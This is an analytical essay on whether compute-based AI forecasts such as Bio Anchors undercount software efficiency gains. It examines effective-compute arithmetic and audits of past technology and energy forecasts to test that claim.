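# Do AI forecasts give too much weight to computing power?

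## The question and the terms it uses

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are often based on computation. Current AI systems learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit examples. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and systems trained with more of it have generally performed better. A forecaster can therefore estimate how much arithmetic an AI with a given ability would take, then predict its arrival by working out when developers will be able to supply that much. Researchers call computing power "compute" and forecasts of this kind "compute-based forecasts".

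Some critics argue that these forecasts give compute too much weight. Chips, data centers and budgets are easy to count, but gains in efficiency, which let developers do more with the same chips, are hard to measure, so forecasters tend to make a rough guess. Critics also claim that forecasters of earlier technologies extended the most conspicuous trend and so missed improvements in efficiency or a move to smaller devices.

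The best-known compute-based forecast, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra usually called Bio Anchors, illustrates the worry. It centered the arrival of human-level AI on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, reviews its assumptions. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend on AI chips and how fast the price of computation would fall. But she assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of computation about 30% more productive every year, and later measurements put the figure at about 200%. Including efficiency gains, the computation available for training grew about 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold she had expected. Alexander attributes the wrong date mainly to this error, along with a few smaller ones in the same direction. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this assumption than on any of the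 other three main components of her model.

A single forecast that gives too much weight to computing power cannot show that AI forecasts generally do. To answer the general question, we need to define "too much weight", because it can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may have little bearing on the others.

### What forecasters count

Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. That is a rise of three orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

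Training has two stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it learns general patterns. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance through further training on specialist examples or through rewards for good answers. It has typically taken less compute and more human labor. Using a trained model is called inference, and inference compute is the computation the model uses when it answers. Reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before a final answer, use much more of it.

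Developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training, so the available figures mostly reflect pre-training. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI, makes this point in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). A compute-based forecast can therefore undercount compute itself as well as software.

### Effective compute and the weight of compute

These forecasts represent efficiency as software progress, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year through better algorithms, data or training methods. Ho pictures a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Models built in a given way fall on a rising line, and better software shifts that line to the left. The shift means both that the same capability takes less compute and that the same compute produces more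 capability.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from software progress. Put differently, it is the raw compute that a developer would have had to use to get the same result with the older software. If training compute grows by a factor g_c each year and software progress is g_s, then after t years

E(t) = E(0) × (g_c × g_s)^t

The idea rests on scaling laws, which are simple equations that relate a model's errors to its size and the amount of training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) adds software progress to such a law. Let N be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the size of the training data. Training then takes about 6ND FLOP. Better software has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(α′t) and D by e^(β′t) after t years. Effective compute is therefore 6ND × e^((α′+β′)t),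 so g_s equals e^(α′+β′). In the paper's data, which cover more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. That makes g_s about 2.8, which most people round to 3× a year.

Because the two growth factors multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. The weight of compute is

w = ln g_c / (ln g_c + ln g_s)

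Compute's weight is the share of yearly growth in effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude, that comes from more computation. Alexander uses measurements of 3.6× a year for training compute and 3.0× for software. The natural logarithms of these figures are 1.28 and 1.10, which add up to 2.38, so compute's weight is 1.28 / 2.38, or about 54%.

Cotra's assumptions give compute a weight of about 80%. Her total is also 3.6×, but it already includes 1.3× for software, which leaves about 2.8× for compute. The gap between 80% and 54% shows one precise sense in which a forecast can overweight compute.

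The measured weight is itself uncertain, because it moves with the estimate of software progress:

| Figures | Training compute, per year | Software, per year | Effective compute, per year | Weight of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions, from Astral Codex Ten | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 80% |
| Later measurements, from Astral Codex Ten | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 54% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, slow software | 5× | 2× | 10× | 70% |
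| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, fast software | 5× | 6× | 30× | 47% |
| Same compute growth, with Ho's best guess for software | 5× | 10× | 50× | 41% |

Ho's 80% interval around his best guess is 2× to 50×, which would put the weight anywhere from 70% to 29%. The last row is also rough because his guess covers post-training, which the 5× mostly leaves out.

Effective compute is a simplification, as *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on it, acknowledges. One weak point is that the formula treats the software gain as the same at every scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces this constant with a function f(C), where a new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method's result with C. Its experiments suggest that for some important innovations f grows as C grows, which makes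 the gain scale-dependent. Where such gains dominate, part of what the formula attributes to software exists only because developers bought more chips.

The other weak point is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can cut the compute needed for a known capability, often drastically, but it cannot by itself produce a capability that no model yet has. So only one of the two readings of Ho's graph applies to distillation.

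### Three ways to overweight compute

A forecaster can get the growth rate of software wrong, as Cotra did. This is the most straightforward mistake and, in principle, the easiest to check, because one can compare the rate in the forecast with the best measurement since.

Compute can also get the wrong share of the credit for past progress. Ho and Besiroglu's team estimated that training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, and that software progress was worth about another 22,000-fold. They describe compute's share as "slightly under two-thirds", but the weight formula gives 58%. Their other method, which averages how much each factor reduces prediction errors, gave compute 60–95%.

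The split also depends on the period and on which improvements are counted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of 10^5 to 10^6 from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI models about four years apart, and that more efficient pre-training accounts for 5× to 50× of this. Raw compute accounts for the remaining factor of about 20,000, or 72–86% of the growth on a log scale. With post-training improvements included, effective compute grew closer to ten million-fold, and raw compute's share falls to about 61%.

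A forecast can credit compute with gains that came from software and still be right. Suppose someone plots capability against training compute alone and extends the line. The slope includes the contribution of software, so the forecast comes out right as long as both inputs keep growing at their old rates. It fails if growth in one changes and growth in the other doesn't. If compute growth dropped from 3.6× to 1.5× a year, this forecaster would expect effective compute to grow about 2.1× a year. If software carried on at 3.0×, the true figure would be 4.5×. But if most software gains were scale-dependent, software would slow along with compute, and this forecast would be closer to the truth than one that assumed software would continue at 3.0×.

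The remaining mistake is to look only at frontier progress, which is improvement in the best capability that exists. Catch-up progress is the fall in the resources needed to match an existing capability. A forecast can correctly predict when the next frontier model will arrive and still be wrong about how soon a much cheaper model will do the same work, and on how small a machine. Distillation makes this error more likely because it spreads capabilities faster without directly advancing the frontier.

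Published efficiency figures can hide the difference between training and inference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which costs halve every six to eight months, and argues that they only appear to agree. Two of them measure the efficiency of training. The third measures the efficiency of inference, where the gain comes mostly from distilling large models into "mini" versions.

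The effect of neglecting software progress depends on what is being forecast. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that takes 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022. If software improves 3× a year, training a model of the same ability takes only about 1,000 chips two years later. A forecaster who assumed 1.3× would have expected about 5,900. Inspectors who want to detect such training therefore have to watch ever smaller clusters, so considering only frontier models is a mistake with practical consequences.

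A capability that is six orders of magnitude of effective compute away would arrive in just under six years at 10.7× a year, and in nearly eleven at 3.6×. The same neglect therefore makes forecasts of the resources for a fixed task too high and forecasts of capability dates too late. Total resource use is a separate question, because developers can use the savings for larger runs, and so far they have. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020.

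### The argument in four premises

The claim that AI forecasts repeat an old mistake breaks down into four premises:

1. Older technology forecasts extended the most conspicuous trend and missed gains in efficiency.
2. Compute is the conspicuous trend in AI.
3. AI forecasts give compute more weight than its real contribution.
4. The older cases are enough like AI for their lesson to carry over.

Premise 3 matters most to the argument. If comparing forecasts with measurements shows that it is true, then AI forecasts give too much weight to compute, whatever happened in earlier decades. If it is false, the history in premises 1 and 4 is not enough to support the conclusion. That history is mainly a reason to suspect a bias before the AI evidence is in, and perhaps a reason to expect one to persist.

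Testing Premise 1 requires forecast audits, meaning later studies that score published forecasts against what happened. These audits must look for false negatives, which are developments that forecasters did not predict, because a study that scores only the predictions people made will never find a missed efficiency gain. The premise would be weaker if forecasters had predicted efficiency gains that never arrived about as often as they overlooked real ones, or if their errors followed no pattern.

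There is plenty of evidence for premise 2. The headline figures on Epoch's dashboard cover training compute, chip sales, chip prices and the size of data centers. Software efficiency appears in the introduction as a driver of progress but has no figure of its own. Gundlach and Fogelson's team call compute growth "relatively straightforward to measure" and say the field still lacks a clear accounting of algorithmic progress. Ho finds estimates of software progress ranging from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The premise would be weaker if forecasters switched to extending a different trend. One candidate is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says has been doubling about every seven months. Forecasters can extrapolate that trend without estimating how much of it comes from chips and how much from software.

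Testing premise 3 means comparing the weight a forecast gives compute with the measured weight over the same years. A forecast that includes software progress at a defensible rate does not overweight compute, even if it contains many charts about chips. Strong scale dependence would count against the premise, because the formula would then understate compute's contribution. So would a finding that much apparent software progress is really extra computation in post-training or inference, which the usual count of training compute leaves out.

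Premise 4 is an analogy between AI and older technologies, and it is weakest where they differ in a relevant way. The clearest such difference may be in how small models are made. If they get most of their ability from larger models, through distillation, then miniaturization in AI depends on the conspicuous trend toward larger models and cannot simply replace it. An older device that shrank without any help from its larger predecessors would then be a poor guide to AI.

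## How accurate past technology forecasts were

If older forecasters followed conspicuous trends and missed gains in efficiency, as premise 1 says, we should see two patterns in their record. Forecasts that extend a trend should be less accurate than forecasts based on judgement, because an expert can at least allow for things that nobody has plotted. Capabilities should also tend to arrive earlier than forecast, because the missed gains would speed up progress.

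Researchers have checked thousands of old forecasts against what happened. Most of this work covers predictions about technology in general that gave a date. A smaller body of work covers predictions of cost and is more informative for premise 1.

### Four audits of dated predictions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts independently grade each item on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true and 2 meant a good one that had come true. About 45% of the items had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as correct.

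Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they probably meant that this many would come true, even though the list includes such things as human hibernation for months at a time. After the 100 items, the book gives 25 "less likely" ones, on which Kahn and Wiener would have taken even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That corresponds to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each item on the main list should have had a better than 83% chance. Being right 45% of the time at that level of confidence is much worse than untrained people do on general-knowledge questions, where they tend to be right 70–80% of the time when they claim 90%.

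Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The judges gave their best grades to forecasts such as cheap high-capacity communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

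A larger project began as work for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, collected forecasts that named a technology, an event and a date, and then looked for evidence of when the event occurred. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) published the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of its horizon, the number of years between the making of the forecast and the date it named. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. They examined nine attributes, including the maturity and complexity of the technology, and found that only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

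Forecasts were much more accurate over shorter horizons. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives success rates of 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for horizons of eleven years or more. The consultancy's original sample had only about 300 forecasts, so it later repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts with shorter horizons were again more accurate.

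Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts, then commissioned a follow-up from Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the 2013 paper. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) considered only horizons of ten years or more and covered population, economics, energy and the environment as well as technology. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, found 761 specific enough to assess, and verified 435. Under the same 30% rule, 152 of the 435 (35%) succeeded. In this study the success rate barely changed with the horizon, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11–20 years and 36% beyond 20 years.

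Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, extracted 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided", from five publications from 1991 to 2000 that described the military technology of about 2020. One of the publications was a novel. Ten senior army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with between four and ten of them scoring each one. A statement counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world by 2020, there was a tested and qualified prototype, a product for sale or a system in use, even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best. The mean score was 0.76.

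They also found that accuracy varied by subject. The 38 statements about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Sensing scored 0.95 and direct-fire weapons 0.50. A gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on how one counts the half-true statements.

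| Audit | Forecasts scored | What counts as correct | Result for horizons beyond ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, from 1967, for 2000 | Average grade of "good" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, all on technology | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435, on six subjects | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35%, including ten-year forecasts |
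| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s, for about 2020 | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | Mean score of 0.76 |

### Why the audits disagree about long horizons

Estimates of the accuracy of long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti did not penalize a forecast if the technology came early. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would be available in 2020, and armies were using it by 2005, their rule counts the forecast as entirely correct. The 30% rule counts it as a failure, because the weapon would have had to become available no earlier than about 2013. This matters for premise 1, because we would expect capabilities to arrive well ahead of schedule if forecasters had missed efficiency gains. A score of 0.76 could include many such cases.

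Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply with horizon, while Mullins found no decline, although the two studies used the same rule and shared an author. This difference is harder to explain, but part of it may come from the horizons they covered. Fye and colleagues compared forecasts of up to ten years with longer ones, and dropped horizons beyond 20 years as outliers. Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years, and 260 of her 435 were for more than 20 years ahead. Accuracy may well drop within the first decade or so and then level off.

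That still leaves a success rate of 14% in one study and about 35% in the other for forecasts of similar length. The choice of documents seems to explain the gap better than the subject matter does. Population is easier to project than technology, but Mullins's technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, at 37%. Two of her sources were NASA reports on space technology, and 34 of their 65 forecasts succeeded. If her team filed all of these under technology, only 13 of the remaining 63 technology forecasts succeeded, or 21%, much closer to the 14%. Unlike most forecasters, NASA could also build some of what it predicted.

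The 30% rule is also more lenient toward long forecasts. A ten-year forecast has a target seven years wide, and a 30-year forecast has one 19 years wide. Mullins worked out how often a blind guess would succeed, on the assumption that the event is equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. For a horizon of t years and a 30% margin the chance is

(1 + 2 × 0.3 × t) / 59

Guesses would succeed by chance 12% of the time at ten years, 22% at 20 years and 32% at 30 years. Mullins compared every forecast with a single chance rate of 21%, the average over all horizons from one to 36 years. Compared with the chance rate for their own length, the ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as guesses would have. Forecasts beyond 20 years succeeded 36% of the time, against a chance rate of 23% to 38%. So although the success rate is flat, skill seems to fall considerably as forecasts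 get longer.

These chance rates aren't very reliable, because they depend on the 59-year span, which comes from the data themselves, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* calls the baseline unconvincing. But any rule that sets the margin as a percentage of the horizon makes distant dates easier to hit. I therefore take the two studies together as weak evidence that accuracy falls with horizon, and that the equal success rates overstate how well forecasters predict more than 20 years ahead.

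### Extending trends compared with using judgement

Trend forecasts did better than judgement in these audits, although Premise 1 would lead us to expect the opposite. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Mullins reports a 48% success rate for quantitative trend analysis, 41% for qualitative trend analysis, 38% for models, 30% for games and scenarios, and 16% for expert opinion. Quantitative trend analysis did significantly better, in the statistical sense, than expert opinion and than games and scenarios, but its advantage over models was not statistically significant.

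The 2013 paper found that expert sourcing produced the largest number of forecasts whose events eventually happened, while quantitative methods were most accurate about the date. Experts seem good at judging whether something will occur, and trends are better for judging when. Compute-based forecasts are mainly attempts to predict dates.

I would not make much of the size of the gap in Mullins's data. Half of the 38 successful forecasts from quantitative trends came from one NASA document, *Outlook for Space*, which contributed 28 forecasts in total. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends is 19 out of 52, or 37%, about the same as for models. NASA's forecasts were also hard to score, as 79% of the verdicts on them required a "moderate" amount of interpretation. The figure for expert opinion rests almost entirely on one RAND study from 1964, so the comparison between methods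 is largely between NASA and RAND.

Some of RAND's failures are odd, too. The study predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, but Mullins's researchers pointed out that the bazooka dates from 1942. The forecasters may have had something else in mind, but a forecast like this counts as a failure because the event happened too early. Still, New Space Economy reports that forecasts based on numerical trends also did better in the larger sample of 1,055, and none of the audits found the opposite.

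Forecasters did best in the fields with the steadiest trends. These were computers and communication in the 1967 list, computers and robotics in the 2013 paper, and information technologies in the military forecasts. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was steadily improving and getting cheaper, and this trend was already apparent in 1967, so forecasters could rely on it. Albright also suggests that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, may have made the field more predictable.

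The good record of trend extrapolation in computing counts against the claim that conspicuous trends mislead forecasters, but it doesn't refute the claim as it applies to AI. Moore's law is itself a trend in miniaturization. Smaller transistors are faster, use less power and cost less, so anyone who extended the trend in the price or speed of computing automatically included the gains from making things smaller. Price and performance are outputs that reflect every kind of improvement, whether or not the forecaster knows about it, while training compute is one input out of several. Extending an output has worked fairly well in computing, but that leaves open whether extending a single input does too.

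Audits by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Mullins also broke the results down by method. Events dated by quantitative trend analysis happened on average 0.6 years later than forecast, with a median of 1.75 years later. Events dated by models happened on average 1.4 years earlier than forecast, and those dated by expert opinion 6.3 years earlier. If extending a trend made forecasters miss improvements, trend analysis should have given dates that were too late, but of these three methods it was the only one whose dates were too early on average.

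These averages cover only the forecast events that had happened, and many had not. Including events that are still to come would make every method look more optimistic, which strengthens the point about trends. The expert average comes from just 19 events, some of which may have happened before anyone made the forecast, as the bazooka did. An average over many fields could also be near zero even if forecasters were consistently too pessimistic about some technologies and too optimistic about others.

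### Audits of cost forecasts

Cost forecasts avoid several of these problems. They give a number, so there is little room to argue about whether an event has occurred, and an auditor can see the size and direction of the error.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested pure extrapolation. They put themselves at a date in the past, ignored everything that came later, forecast the cost of a technology by a fixed rule, and then looked at the actual cost. They did this for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to beer and industrial chemicals. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. Their model is a random walk with drift,

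y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change, negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecast τ years ahead takes the average change over the last m years and continues it. The expected squared error is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The formula includes τ because shocks accumulate over time. It includes τ²/m because the forecaster has only m years of data from which to estimate the slope, and any error in the slope grows with the length of the forecast. The formula was tested on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, with m = 5. After it was adjusted for some persistence in the shocks from one year to the next, it described the actual errors well.

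For DRAM, a type of computer memory, the estimates are μ = −0.45 and K = 0.38. A ten-year extrapolation would predict a 90-fold fall in cost, and the formula (without the correction for persistent shocks) gives a typical error of about 2.1 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of eight in either direction. Because cost falls so quickly, an error of this size shifts the predicted date for reaching a given price by less than five years. For aluminum, with μ = −0.02 and K = 0.08, the typical error in cost is only a factor of about 1.5, but that equals about 22 years of progress. Dates are easier to forecast when a trend is steep, even if it is also noisy. I think this is part of the reason forecasters of computing did so well in the audits of dated predictions.

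Farmer and Lafond assume that forecast errors are symmetric, so that costs fall faster than forecast about as often as they fall more slowly. This assumption fits the pooled data, so there is no evidence here that extrapolation generally underestimates progress. They also found that trends sometimes break, but not sharply or often enough to make forecasting useless.

The study's design favors extrapolation in one respect, because it dropped 13 of its original 66 technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. One of them was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, according to the study. Those forecasters expected too much progress, which is the opposite of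 the error in premise 1.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took past expert forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies, produced forecasts from the same period with simple models, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. Some of the models extrapolated costs over time, as in Moore's law. Others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to it.

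But every method, including the models, underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, due to widespread policies and to social and market forces. The underestimate is the clearest support for premise 1 in the audits discussed so far. *Clean technology cost projections*, a more recent data paper, reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

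The same result counts against the diagnosis in premise 1, however. The experts were further off than the models, apparently because they extended the trend too little. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar power had already done this. A forecaster who simply extended the past trend would have done better, though still not well enough. Laura Diaz Anadon, a co-author of the energy study, cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that it covers one period and a set of correlated technologies. If government support drove down the costs of solar, wind and batteries together, the six underestimates may be closer to one or two independent ones.

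*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from time alone with forecasts from cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods err in the same direction and by a similar amount. We should expect this if production usually grows at a steady rate, because time and cumulative production then carry much the same information. The choice of variable begins to matter only when the two stop growing together. Similarly, tracking training compute alone begins to matter for AI forecasts only when compute and the other drivers of progress stop growing together.

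Expert judgement may still be useful for explaining a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method where experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customization it needs, and a model converts the ratings into a likely rate of cost decline. The paper also reports a test on solar and onshore wind power, in which the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Asking experts about a technology's underlying features seems to work better than asking them for its future price.

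### Wording, selection and missing baselines

All the scores for dated predictions depend on how the auditors read the forecasts, many of which are vague. One of the 1964 forecasts in Mullins's data says that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Open Philanthropy points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. Mullins therefore drew up a dictionary in which "several" means four to ten and "likely" means that the event will happen. Even so, 41% of her verdicts required moderate or heavy interpretation. Kott and Perconti removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made" and turned each forecast into a flat assertion.

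These steps make scoring possible, but they discard the forecaster's uncertainty. Someone who gave an event a 65% chance is scored the same as someone who was certain of it. How good a success rate of 35% or 45% is depends on how confident the forecasters were, which we usually don't know. Kahn and Wiener are an exception because they stated their confidence.

Mullins also treated every forecast as a claim that an event would first occur around a certain year, which doesn't suit many of them. Her data lists a 1967 forecast about population in the year 2000 as a failure with a 35-year error, because the predicted condition had already been met in 1965. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. I agree about the exact percentages, but it is still informative that the same fields came out as easiest to forecast in several audits with different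 flaws.

Selection is another problem, because most forecasts are never audited. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), a professional futurist explains that forecasts often belong to the client and stay private, and that there is little incentive to re-examine old ones. Of the public ones, auditors keep those with a clear date and a checkable event. Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigor, and her team could not verify more than 300 of the forecasts in them. Kott and Perconti left out naval, air and nuclear technology and anything too sensitive to check from open sources. The audited forecasts are probably better than average, and they probably lean toward things people already measured.

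An 80% success rate in computing is more impressive if the forecasts were difficult. If everyone in 1967 expected businesses to use more computers, predicting it took little skill. Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled experts on the same 100 items at the time, so we can't tell how many of the predictions informed people would have disagreed with. Kott and Perconti have no baseline for comparison either.

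Mullins uses a blind guess as her baseline, but she draws too much from it. She concludes that all the forecasting methods beat an uninformed guess, even though expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time in her trimmed sample and the guess 21%. Her test checks whether the data prove that a method is worse than guessing. When they don't, she infers that the method is better, which does not follow. The cost studies have sounder baselines. Farmer and Lafond extrapolate with a simple rule that anyone can apply, and Meng and colleagues in effect used rules of this kind as the baseline for judging experts.

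### Developments that nobody predicted

The most serious limitation would remain even if forecasts were precise, public and easy to compare. The audits of dated predictions score only what forecasters predicted, so they miss the false negatives that premise 1 is about. In statistical terms, they measure precision,

true positives / (true positives + false positives)

when testing premise 1 requires recall,

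true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A forecaster who makes 100 predictions and gets 80 right has a precision of 80%, whether the list omitted five important developments or 500. The high score for Kahn and Wiener's 1967 computing predictions therefore means that most of them came true, but it doesn't measure how well they anticipated the development of computing as a whole.

Kott and Perconti did not analyze false negatives, the technologies that forecasters missed. They call this "perhaps a far more profound limitation" of their work than the vagueness and subjectivity of the scoring, and say the rest of the literature shares it. They argue that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one, because a country that overlooks an important weapon may face an enemy that foresaw it.

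A few designs do somewhat better. Forecasts that something will not happen can expose surprises. Mullins's data include none of these, but Kott and Perconti's include a few, such as a forecast that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020. They also describe a 30-year study of mental health care in which forecasters considered 18 possible developments in 1981, expected nine to occur and nine not to, and were wrong about five. Forecasting tournaments extend this idea by asking everyone the same questions in advance, so a forecaster who gives a low probability to something that then happens gets a bad score. The tournament in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* had 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers. All of these designs still miss developments that nobody thought to ask about.

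An auditor could also work backward, listing developments that turned out to be important without looking at any forecasts, and then searching the old forecasts for them. This method is prone to hindsight bias. The US National Academies, in their work on disruptive technologies, observe that after a surprise it is usually obvious that useful information was available beforehand. But there was also plenty of information pointing to things that never happened. An audit that starts from the surprises will therefore always find missed signals, whereas one that starts from the predictions will find none. The auditor also needs a rule for deciding which forecasters should have mentioned a given development, since a report on weapons should not be faulted for omitting refrigerators.

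Forecasts of a total quantity avoid much of this problem. If someone forecasts the cost of solar modules in 2019, a new manufacturing method will lower the actual cost even if the forecaster had never heard of it, so the omission produces a measurable error. I therefore give the result from Meng and colleagues more weight on this question than all four audits of dated predictions. It is the only one of these studies that compares past expert judgement with a quantity that unforeseen improvements would change, and it found that experts had predicted too little progress in almost every case. Energy demand is another such quantity. According to a review that New Space Economy describes, American forecasts from 1950 to 1980 often underestimated surprises that their models left out, including the efficiency gains that followed the oil embargoes.

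## Efficiency and miniaturization that forecasters missed

Energy forecasts are the best test of premise 1, because dozens of forecasters predicted the same quantity for the same year. American energy analysts of the 1960s and 1970s often ended their projections in 2000 because it was a round number, so reviewers could later compare those forecasts with a single measurement. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) made that comparison in *What Can History Teach Us?* and found that actual energy use was at the very bottom of the forecast range, a level almost every forecaster had thought implausible.

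### American energy use in 2000

*United States energy through the year 2000* (Dupree and West, 1972), an Interior Department report and the last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, assumed that energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, about its rate over the previous two decades. It forecast use of 201 exajoules (EJ) in 2000; an exajoule is a million trillion joules. Actual use was 105 EJ, or 103 EJ by another figure that Craig and colleagues give.

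An error of nearly a factor of two came from a modest difference in growth rates. Over the 28 years from 1972 to 2000, the rate that did occur was

g = 1.036 × (105/201)^(1/28) − 1 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2% a year, and the lower figure for actual use gives the same rounded answer.

Energy use equals economic output multiplied by energy intensity, which is the energy used per dollar of output. For several decades before the embargo, energy use and output had grown at about the same rate, so intensity barely changed and forecasters could leave it out. After 1973, leaving it out no longer worked. According to the national accounts, the American economy grew by about 3.2% a year from 1972 to 2000 after inflation, so intensity must have fallen by about 1.9% a year, or roughly 40% in total. If energy use had kept pace with output, the country would have used about 180 EJ in 2000, so slower economic growth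 explains only about 20 EJ of the overestimate and the change in intensity explains the other 75 or so.

The embargo and a second oil shock in 1979 made energy expensive, so factories, small businesses and homeowners bought more efficient equipment. Governments added efficiency standards. Engineers had also begun to calculate how far existing equipment was from its physical limits, and nearly all of their studies concluded that the country was using much more energy than made economic sense. Some of the fall in energy intensity came instead from the economy's shift from heavy industry toward services, which use less energy per dollar of output.

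Forecasters who knew about the embargo made much the same mistake as earlier ones, who could not have known when it would come. The Interior Department's 1975 revision accounted for higher prices and new policies but still forecast energy use of 172 EJ, more than 65% too high. In 1979, the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson published a forecast that assumed oil at about $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000, at that year's prices. Both assumptions were about right, yet their forecast of energy use was 168 EJ, more than 60% too high. Craig and colleagues cite later work by Alan Sanstad and others, who found that models of this type give the correct answer for 2000 only when the prices entered are several times higher than the actual ones. Sanstad's explanation is that the models could not represent technology improving in response to prices.

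This is strong evidence for premise 1, because the forecast was badly wrong even with the right prices. The error was in how much people would change their equipment and habits in response to those prices.

### Why forecasters were slow to change their minds

In *Forecasting*, the political scientist William Ascher (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transportation and technology. He found this kind of slowness repeatedly and called it "assumption drag". Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2013), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, define it as the continued use of assumptions after the data have contradicted them.

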